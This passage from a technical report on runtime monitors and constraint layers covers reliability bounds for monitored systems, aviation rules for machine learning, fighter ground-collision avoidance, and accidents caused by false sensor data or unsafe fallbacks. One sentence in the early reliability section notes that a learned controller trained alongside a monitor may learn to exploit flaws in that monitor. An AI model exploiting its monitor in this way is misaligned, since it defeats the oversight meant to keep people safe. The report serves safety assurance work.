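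Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so the simple channel must be imperfect for this to happen. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The probability of a system failure is then at most

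*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple channel is imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in a million. This calculation holds despite the shared difficulties that Knight and Leveson found, because the simple channel was either perfect or imperfect when its developers finished it, and a difficult input cannot change that. Such an input can make two programs fail together only if both already contain faults.

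In practice, nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. For instance, the engineers may have misunderstood the hazard that both channels are meant to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that a shared error makes both channels useless. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

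where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the estimates that apply if there is no such error. This form requires the remaining doubts about the two channels to be independent. If *C* is only one in 100,000, the bound in the example rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the shared doubt. Further work on either channel alone would hardly improve it.

Training a learned controller with the monitor in place can also invalidate the argument, because the controller may learn to exploit any flaw in the monitor. The controller's failure rate then depends on whether the monitor is perfect, and an assessor would have to use the rate for a flawed monitor.

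The estimate of *p*<sub>B</sub> is the weakest part of the method, because it rests largely on expert judgement. This probability can be read as the fraction of monitors developed with equal care that would contain a fault, but nobody has a large record of comparable monitors to count. A program that meets its specification is still imperfect if the specification puts the boundary in the wrong place, because the program will then fail to prevent accidents. Simplicity helps because reviewers can examine a short program completely and may be able to prove that it is correct. Hardware wears out however good its design, so engineers have to calculate its probability of failure separately.

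Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to monitors that intervene when they should not. A reliable primary controller does not protect against this, because a false intervention can interrupt a correct command. The risk is at most the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false interventions, multiplied by the rate at which a monitor with such a fault would intervene. This gives designers another reason to keep the monitor simple.

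### Rules for machine learning in late 2026

Aviation regulators have not adopted a general rule that lets a certified constraint layer replace assurance of a learned model. In Europe, the main proposal is EASA's NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in systems that assist people or work with them. According to Ryan, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A further proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

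EASA's technical guidance goes further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft for comment until 12 August. The draft covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may be absent during the operation. The previous issue, from 2024, covered only models that EASA expected developers to freeze before approval.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one possible means of compliance. EASA will not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because the component belongs to a larger system, and at first it will accept no learned components at Level A or B. A constraint layer could still lead to a lower level, because the design of the whole system can affect which level engineers initially assign to the learned component. But EASA has not said in general terms how much a certified layer would lower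 that level.

EASA already favours a similar approach for software tools that approved organisations use. It told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An organisation that relies on the outputs without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The principle does not transfer directly to an aircraft in flight, because checking a flight command in a fraction of a second is harder than checking an engineering tool's output before anyone uses it.

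The FAA works project by project and agrees on the evidence for each project in an issue paper, which records how the applicant will satisfy the existing rules. In its agreement with Collins Aerospace on the network that recommends cruising altitudes, the FAA did not accept less assurance for the network just because it is one component of a larger program. The FAA's presentation of the roadmap (2024) includes runtime assurance as a subject for supporting research. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assessed runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk and recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

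Another FAA-sponsored project takes a different approach to the most critical functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neural network that uses cameras on the nose and wings to help align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. Paul and colleagues assume the network needs Level A and build a safety argument around three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is what the users need, correctness means the system behaves as specified, and innocuity means anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. Paul and colleagues consider the results promising but say the method needs further work, and their report is not FAA policy.

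The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would give both regulators a common process for developing learned models. It drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. The draft that the two organizations presented to the FAA that August limited risk through the development process and the standard's narrow scope. Their presentation did not mention runtime assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of evaluating the finished one.

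ASTM's example autopilot learns in flight, so it would fall outside both the joint standard's scope and the FAA's plans for its first approvals, which cover only models that do not change after deployment. F3269-21 describes how to put a constraint layer around such an autopilot, but the designer would still have to persuade a regulator to accept it. The joint standard was still a draft in late October 2026, and EUROCAE was planning a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

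## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the turn became a dive. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover. At that first call, the student's aircraft was at 12,320 feet and 587 knots, according to *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016). At the second call, two seconds later, it was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive. As the instructor called a third time, with the aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, software took over the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

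The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force had begun installing on F-16s in September 2014. It is a Simplex layer in which the pilot is the primary controller and one fixed manoeuvre is the backup.

### From terrain map to pull-up

Mark Skoog managed the project at NASA, and Amy Burns ran the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Slides by Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, and an interview that Burns gave to Air & Space Forces Magazine describe the same cycle:

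1. GPS and inertial sensors establish where the aircraft is and how it is moving.
2. The software looks up the ground ahead in a digital terrain map that the pilot loaded before take-off. It divides the area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
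4. It compares this path with the terrain profile plus a safety margin. As the two approach each other, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds.
5. If the path touches the profile, the autopilot takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls at 5 g.
6. When the aircraft will clear the terrain, the autopilot hands control back.

A fixed trigger altitude would not work because the height needed to recover varies widely. At constant speed, a 5 g pull out of a 55-degree dive at 652 knots takes about 3,800 feet, while the same pull out of a 10-degree dive at 400 knots takes about 50 feet. Both figures exclude the delay and the roll. A trigger altitude that was safe for the first dive would make low flying impossible. The F-22 programme nevertheless replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude and kept only the recovery manoeuvres, which made the system easier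 to install.

Designers chose a single manoeuvre over having the computer work out the best escape for each situation because they could verify it in advance and it needs little computing power. Pilots also learn to fly this manoeuvre themselves, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity improved pilots' opinion of the system. A conscious pilot can add to the manoeuvre. The first conscious pilot whom Auto GCAS saved, in November 2014, pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the automatic pull alone. A pilot who is disoriented but awake can also start a recovery manually with the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

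### Why preventing collisions comes third

The engineers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. When these conflict, the higher one overrides the lower, so the system is designed to leave an aircraft unprotected in some situations.

"Do no harm" comes first because the autopilot has enough authority to crash the aircraft. If the inertial navigation failed and the software computed the wrong up direction, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Skoog's slides therefore require reasonable certainty that a manoeuvre will not make matters worse. Monitors check the subsystems that supply Auto GCAS, and a failure in any of them blocks the automatic recovery. Recovery is also blocked during aerial refuelling, because a sudden pull-up could make the aircraft hit the tanker. The system also stays inactive when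 the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The pilot can interrupt any manoeuvre.

The second requirement, "do not interfere," came from the failure of earlier warning systems. Engineers had put six ground-warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS, and Burns told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and those who were awake often found that the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off. "Do not interfere" ranks above preventing collisions because a system that pilots switch off cannot prevent any. To meet this requirement, Auto GCAS does not activate during landings, and its terrain map has to be accurate enough to avoid false alarms.

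### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid interfering with the pilot, the designers needed to know when a pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and each started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After every run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre.

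The researchers measured the timing as "time available", which reaches zero at the last moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. Time available is much shorter than the time to impact. In the dive of May 2016, when the student was losing about 900 feet a second, an aircraft with zero time available would still have been more than four seconds from the ground. The study led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the designers do not count the activation as a nuisance.

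Burns's team set the trigger even later, at between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds. That leaves enough time for a computer to recover the aircraft, but too little for a pilot to notice the danger and recover unaided. It also leaves little room for error, because an aircraft flying at 900 feet a second travels about 225 feet in a quarter of a second. The system's separate safety margins have to cover any inaccuracy in the map, the navigation or the predicted path.

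Test crews therefore approached the limit in stages. They simulated every run first. They began with at least 4 seconds available and worked down to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported more than 1,600 automatic recoveries over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the pilot flew low enough to kick up dust from the desert without triggering the system.

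Different missions need different safety margins, because pilots must dive toward the ground to attack a target there. Pilots can choose between a "norm" mode with ordinary buffers and a "min" mode for low flying, with smaller buffers and less protection. They can also turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch increased pilots' trust. One pilot in a study of the system's introduction predicted that a single false fly-up (an automatic pull-up when no collision is coming) would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

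That prediction seems to have been too pessimistic. A member of the Air Force's 422nd test squadron told Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, that the squadron had seen three nuisance fly-ups in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flew 200 hours a year would have one about every 20 months, although test squadrons fly differently from ordinary ones. Early users complained most about strafing (firing guns at ground targets), because a slow, shallow approach or a very fast, steep one could trigger a recovery. Jaros had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked the system, and another test pilot told him that unnecessary fly-ups were easy to recognise and cancel.

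### Saves and the 98% estimate

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli division of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

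Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The unconscious student would almost certainly have crashed. For a conscious pilot, the main evidence is the late trigger, because with less than 0.8 seconds left only someone already reacting could have escaped. Reported saves have also become rarer. Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved up to July 2020, so even Galaor's figures add only two aircraft over the following six years. Fewer pilots may be getting into trouble, or the Air Force may be slower to confirm and publish saves.

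AFRL also states that flight into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But Air Force officials were already giving the 98% as their hope before the system was installed, so it is not a result from service. At that time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that such crashes had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, reported a more modest projection of 14 aircraft and 10 people saved over the F-16's remaining life. The system has already saved more than 10 people and close to 14 aircraft.

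The best evidence would be the number of ground collisions per flight hour before and after installation. The available judgements are favourable but not numerical. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) write in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* that the system significantly reduced the collision rate on military fighters where warnings had failed to. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at AFRL, told Wetsig that it had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the newer F-16s that carry it. Price's laboratory developed the system and LeClair's team included people who had tested it, so neither is disinterested, though both know the aircraft well.

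### Crashes it did not prevent

Two F-16 pilots flew into the sea or the ground in November and December 2014, when installation of Auto GCAS was just beginning. A pilot whom the system saved at about that time had known both men, and wrote to AFRL that earlier installation might have prevented their deaths.

A crash in South Korea in May 2023 further illustrates the system's limits. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an F-16 that took off from Osan Air Base into thick cloud and lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds later. The combined GPS and inertial unit began producing invalid data. The aircraft indicated that Auto GCAS had failed, which also disabled the recovery the pilot could have started manually. The main attitude display, which shows the pilot where the horizon is, was wrong but kept moving and gave no sign of a fault. It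 disagreed with the standby instrument, and the pilot became disoriented, descended unintentionally and ejected about 710 feet above the ground with minor injuries.

Auto GCAS met its first requirement, since a recovery based on invalid data could have flown the aircraft into the ground. But the power loss was a common-cause failure that simultaneously disabled the pilot's horizon display and the automatic system that protects a pilot who has lost the horizon. The investigators named the power loss and the weather as the causes, but not the loss of Auto GCAS.

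In December 2023 another F-16 crashed off South Korea after its GPS and inertial unit failed in bad weather (*F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024). The pilot ejected safely. Auto GCAS needs data from the failed unit, so it presumably could not have helped.

Another *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a fatal crash in Nevada in April 2018. A pilot with the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, flew upside down for about 22 seconds and then pulled into a descending half-loop that reached 8.56 g. He lost consciousness and was completely incapacitated for about five seconds. He began to move the controls again roughly one second before impact. Auto GCAS exists to prevent this kind of accident, but the investigators' summary leaves open whether the aircraft had the system or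 whether it was switched on, so the crash is not evidence for or against it.

Adding only the May 2023 crash to Galaor's 12 saved aircraft gives 12 successes in 13 emergencies, or 92%. With so few cases, true rates of 98% and 85% are both plausible. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure, because the 98% estimate may assume that the system is working when the pilot needs it.

### Adoption by other fleets

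Auto GCAS was easiest to add to aircraft that already had digital flight controls, which needed only new software. More than 600 of the Air Force's newer F-16s had it by about 2019. Older F-16s have analogue flight computers, so engineers had to add digital processor cards before installing the software. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 of them.

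Plans to equip two more fleets were reported in 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18G Growler electronic-warfare aircraft. NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December that Galaor had announced a contract for Israel's F-16s, worth tens of millions of dollars. The US Air Force is expanding and upgrading its F-16 system.

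LeClair and colleagues want to bring automatic ground collision avoidance to small private aircraft, which also still hit the ground despite warning systems. Their test aircraft used an ordinary commercial autopilot and NASA software designed around ASTM's runtime assurance standard. In 53 flights, it avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the team also found critical deficiencies in the software. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, so a small aircraft must start recovering earlier than a fighter, which risks more nuisance activations. Letting the software choose among several escape paths reduced this problem because the aircraft could turn away from a mountain it could not climb over.

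### Avoiding other aircraft as well

Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Auto GCAS does not prevent them, and its pull-up could cause one. AFRL therefore developed a second system, Auto ACAS, for collisions between aircraft that train together. The aircraft continuously exchange data and coordinate how each will move if they come too close. The software has nine avoidance manoeuvres: seven are different combinations of roll and pull, one pushes the nose down, and one locks the controls so that the aircraft holds its course while the other moves.

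The combined version, Auto ICAS, must ensure that a maneuver to avoid another aircraft does not cause a ground collision, or the reverse. AFRL completed successful flight tests in 2017. According to Wetsig, the software was ready for service, but the radio link used in the tests was unsuitable for operations, and the Air Force had no replacement with enough speed and encryption. AFRL was also preparing a version for the F-35 with the United Kingdom, with test flights planned for summer 2022, and Price expected it to face the same obstacle. The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 across the two fleets. Weber's September 2024 account describes Auto ICAS as developed but does not report that any operational squadron flies with it.

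## Failures from false sensor data and unsafe fallback actions

Auto GCAS blocks its own recovery when its navigation unit signals a fault, but some units fail without signalling one. On 7 October 2008 a navigation unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight control computers false readings labelled as valid. The aircraft was not stalling, but the computers responded as they were designed to in a stall, and the manoeuvre threw passengers against the ceiling. A constraint layer can also cause harm when its fallback action is dangerous in the situation or takes effect too late.

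### Qantas 72

Qantas Flight 72, an A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, had an accident while cruising at 37,000 feet. An A330's computers normally carry out the pilot's commands, but they push the nose down if the angle of attack becomes so high that the wing may stall and lose much of its lift. They get this angle from three air data units. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the accident to a fault in one of these units and a gap in how the computers filtered its data.

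For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot distort much. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote an accurate sensor on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three to detect errors. On Flight 72 this went wrong in four steps:

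1. Unit 1 produced a false spike. The computers detected the disagreement and used the last good value for the next 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers accepted the next readings without comparing them. A second spike was present at that moment, and they averaged its 50.6 degrees with the true 2.3 degrees to get about 26.
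4. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall. One moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other added 6.

The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for almost two seconds. The second spike had lasted only about 0.4 seconds past the end of the holding period, but a rate limiter, meant to soften sudden jumps in the data, brought the false value down gradually and prolonged the dive command to about 1.8 seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

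The A330 has three primary flight control computers, and a different one was in charge each time. Each computer has two channels that check each other and run software written by separate teams. This redundancy did not help because every channel used the same algorithm and received the same false data. The channels disagreed briefly, but only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments.

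Airbus had adopted the algorithm in the early 1990s, after flight tests exposed a problem with an earlier version. Reviews, simulations and a safety assessment did not reveal the gap. Analysts relied largely on known equipment failures, and neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen such a unit produce repeated spikes. The unit's processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never found what triggered this fault, which occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation.

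The ATSB classed the accident as hazardous rather than catastrophic. One such event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures. However, a single event is weak evidence that the true rate is within the limit. Even if the true rate were 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above the limit, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no more than one event in that time.

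### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. When a sensor reading crossed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, even if the pilot was trying to do otherwise. This made it similar to a constraint layer, though not strictly one, because it issued its own commands instead of checking the pilot's.

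Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, with a stabiliser movement limit of 0.6 degrees. During development, the company extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. Analysts rated the function as non-hazardous. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that this rating made it acceptable to trigger MCAS from a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that an international panel later concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.

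In October 2018 mechanics fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and its readings differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. The FAA (2020) identified three features of MCAS that turned this error into a loss of control:

- MCAS acted on the faulty sensor alone.
- Whenever the pilots used the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up and then released it, MCAS reset and issued another nose-down command five seconds later.
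- Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was.

The effect could therefore build up. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reversed only 2 degrees, four cycles would leave it 2 degrees further nose-down. Eventually, the pilots could not hold the nose up with the elevators.

The only backup was the crew, who had to diagnose the fault and switch off the electric trim. One crew did so on 28 October, then trimmed by hand and landed in Jakarta. The captain reported the instrument disagreement but not the trim problem. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, faced the same fault among many simultaneous alerts, and did not identify it as a trim failure. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had covered MCAS.

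On 7 November the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but the procedure still relied on pilots to recognise the problem in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Indonesian investigators, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), concluded that the likelihood of a loss of control had not been adequately considered in MCAS's design and certification.

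### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, on an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The computers detected that the airspeed data were unreliable and rejected them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they then disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and changed to a mode with fewer protections, as their designers intended.

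The lost protections included the limit on angle of attack, which had wrongly activated on Qantas 72. *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* notes that the airspeed displays soon recovered and that one pilot mentioned the change of mode aloud. But within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the pilots' commands had taken the aircraft outside its safe range of flight. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that the pilots did not recognise the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died.

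Rejecting the airspeed data was reasonable, since acting on them could have caused an accident like Qantas 72. But the fallback was dangerous because it made the two pilots at the controls fly by hand at a confusing moment and removed a protection against mistakes. Neither pilot had trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings.

### Four remedies and their costs

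Voting among sensors is the most direct protection against a single false reading. On Qantas 72, the middle of the three values would have been close to 2 degrees, and the false reading would have had no effect. Voting requires installing and maintaining extra sensors, and it fails when most of them are wrong in the same way. Airbus had judged a simultaneous failure of two air data units to be extremely improbable. That is plausible for unrelated electronic faults, but ice can block several pitot tubes at once and had already done so on other A330s.

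Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors before MCAS can act. With such a check, a single sensor failure can disable the function, so the aircraft has to be safe to fly without it.

Plausibility checks test whether a reading makes physical sense. The A330's readings are 40 milliseconds apart, so a jump in angle of attack from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between two of them would mean the aircraft was rotating at about 1,200 degrees per second. A rate-of-change check would catch this jump but miss the Lion Air sensor's constant error. Detecting that error would require comparing the reading with another source, such as the other sensor or the aircraft's pitch. Medical devices need similar checks because a faulty glucose sensor can make an automated pump deliver the wrong dose of insulin.

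Every check adds complexity and can introduce new errors. The A330's 1.2-second holding period was meant to guard against bad data, but it left a gap in that protection at the moment it ended. Airbus removed the holding period when it redesigned the algorithm. Making a check's threshold stricter catches more errors, but the check may then reject data from a genuine emergency as implausible.

Limits on the layer's authority reduce the harm when false data get past the checks. The A330's two protective functions could move the elevators by only about 10 degrees in total in those conditions, and they had less authority near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, by which time the computers would have rejected a unit whose reading had stayed wrong for more than one second. In simulations of a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less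 than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. These limits are the main reason the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed an aircraft.

Boeing gave MCAS similar limits after the crashes. It can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it has to stop while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. A layer limited in this way can do less in a real emergency. Such a limit would not work for Auto GCAS, because a gentle pull-up would not save a fighter in a steep dive. Auto GCAS therefore has to rely more heavily on detecting bad data before it acts.

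The fourth remedy is to warn the crew clearly when a sensor or protection has failed. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert the crew when its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Boeing has since made it work on every aircraft. On Qantas 72, the crew had too many warnings. False stall and overspeed alarms kept sounding, and fault messages scrolled past faster than the pilots could deal with them. The pilots needed to know that unit 1's air data were faulty, but that message did not appear in time.

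A warning helps most when it leads to a simple action. After the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected unit if a particular fault message appeared. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure that December, the crew followed the procedure and stopped the false air data. But warnings take up the crew's attention and depend on a quick, correct response. The FAA therefore required the modified 737 MAX to remain safe after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, regardless of how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. To meet this requirement, Boeing added a monitor that compares the flight control computers' trim commands and shuts down erroneous ones.

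### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the taxi started to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

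The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the accident for an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, because a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic and may cause another crash. It is safe only if the car's path is clear and nobody is underneath. The taxi had already stopped, which was safer, but it moved again because its representation of the collision was wrong. A rule that the car must stay put after any possible contact with a person, until a human has checked, would have prevented the dragging. Such a rule would also lead to more blocked streets, which would sometimes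 delay an ambulance. Unlike the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the taxi had no safety driver who might have intervened.

Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the law firm hired by Cruise found no deliberate deception. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission had suspended the company's permits, and Cruise had halted its operations. The regulators had permitted driverless operation based partly on what the company told them, so an incomplete account undermined the permits as well as the company's reputation.

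### Starship's delayed destruction

A large rocket that goes off course cannot stop, so its usual fallback is to destroy itself before it can reach people on the ground. SpaceX's Starship had an automatic system for this on its first full test flight, from Texas on 20 April 2023. The FAA (2023) confirmed that the rocket left its expected path and that the system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the system took nearly a minute to destroy the rocket (Fortune, 2023).

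According to the FAA, the monitor detected the deviation and issued the right command, so the failure was in the fallback itself. If engineers set a safety boundary on the assumption that the rocket will break up within a few seconds, a delay like this one can let debris land well beyond it. An object travelling at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in a minute.

The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX upgraded the system, but according to SpaceNews the company also needed a licence modification before launching again, because the original licence covered only one flight. This fallback is particularly hard to test because a complete test destroys the vehicle. Engineers can test the electronics and explosives separately, but this may not show how a full-size rocket will break up in flight.

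### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland is a reversionary controller that has to finish the flight. It takes over when the pilot can no longer fly, selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It therefore needs working engines, flight controls and navigation for much longer than Auto GCAS does, as well as a suitable runway within range.

According to King Air Magazine, Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019, and the FAA certified it for three types of small aircraft in 2020. More than 1,700 aircraft now carry it. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. At that height, a pilot without extra oxygen can become unable to think clearly within minutes.

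Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the system activated automatically. The two pilots, the only people on board, were conscious. After some confusion, they decided to monitor the system rather than switch it off, because the flying conditions were complex. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, described this as "conservative judgment". The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, reports that it flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet.

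The FAA opened an investigation. In its initial statement, quoted in AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the agency said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The landing shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight, but both pilots could have intervened, so it does not show that the system saved two incapacitated pilots. The emergency also favoured the system, because a loss of cabin pressure need not affect the navigation or flight controls. This one success cannot show how Autoland would cope with false sensor data.

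### Three questions to ask of a fallback

Designers can judge a fallback by asking whether the system can reach it, how long it stays safe, and whom it endangers. They need to ask this for each situation in which the monitor might trigger it. A drone that hovers when it loses its radio link is safe only until its battery runs low, so it needs a second fallback, such as landing. The system may also be unable to reach a fallback because the original fault disabled equipment that the fallback needs.

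| Fallback | Can the system reach it? | How long does it stay safe? | Whom does it endanger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops in its lane | Usually, if the brakes work and there is room | Until other traffic or an approaching emergency makes it unsafe | Following drivers and anyone the car delays |
| Car pulls over | Only if the path is clear and nobody is beneath the car | Usually longer than in a traffic lane | People beside, in front of or under the car |
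| Rocket destroys itself | Only if it breaks up in time | Permanently, once the debris has landed | Anyone under the debris |
| Aircraft lands automatically | Only with a usable runway in range and working controls | Permanently for those on board, but the stopped aircraft may block the runway | People on board and other traffic at the airport |
| Computer returns control to pilots | Only if they are alert, informed and trained for the task | As long as they can fly the aircraft in that condition | Everyone on board |

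The answer to the third question can change even when the machine and its fallback stay the same. If the German Aerospace Center's cargo drone ended its flight over a city instead of unpopulated land, it would stay inside its permitted area but endanger the people below.

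## Independent shutdown systems in nuclear, industrial, rail and power networks

A chemical plant has an easier fallback than an aircraft because it can usually stop. Such plants have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, which defines such a system as any combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. The logic solver is the computer or relay circuit that compares readings with limits. The final elements are the actuators, such as valves, pumps or circuit breakers.

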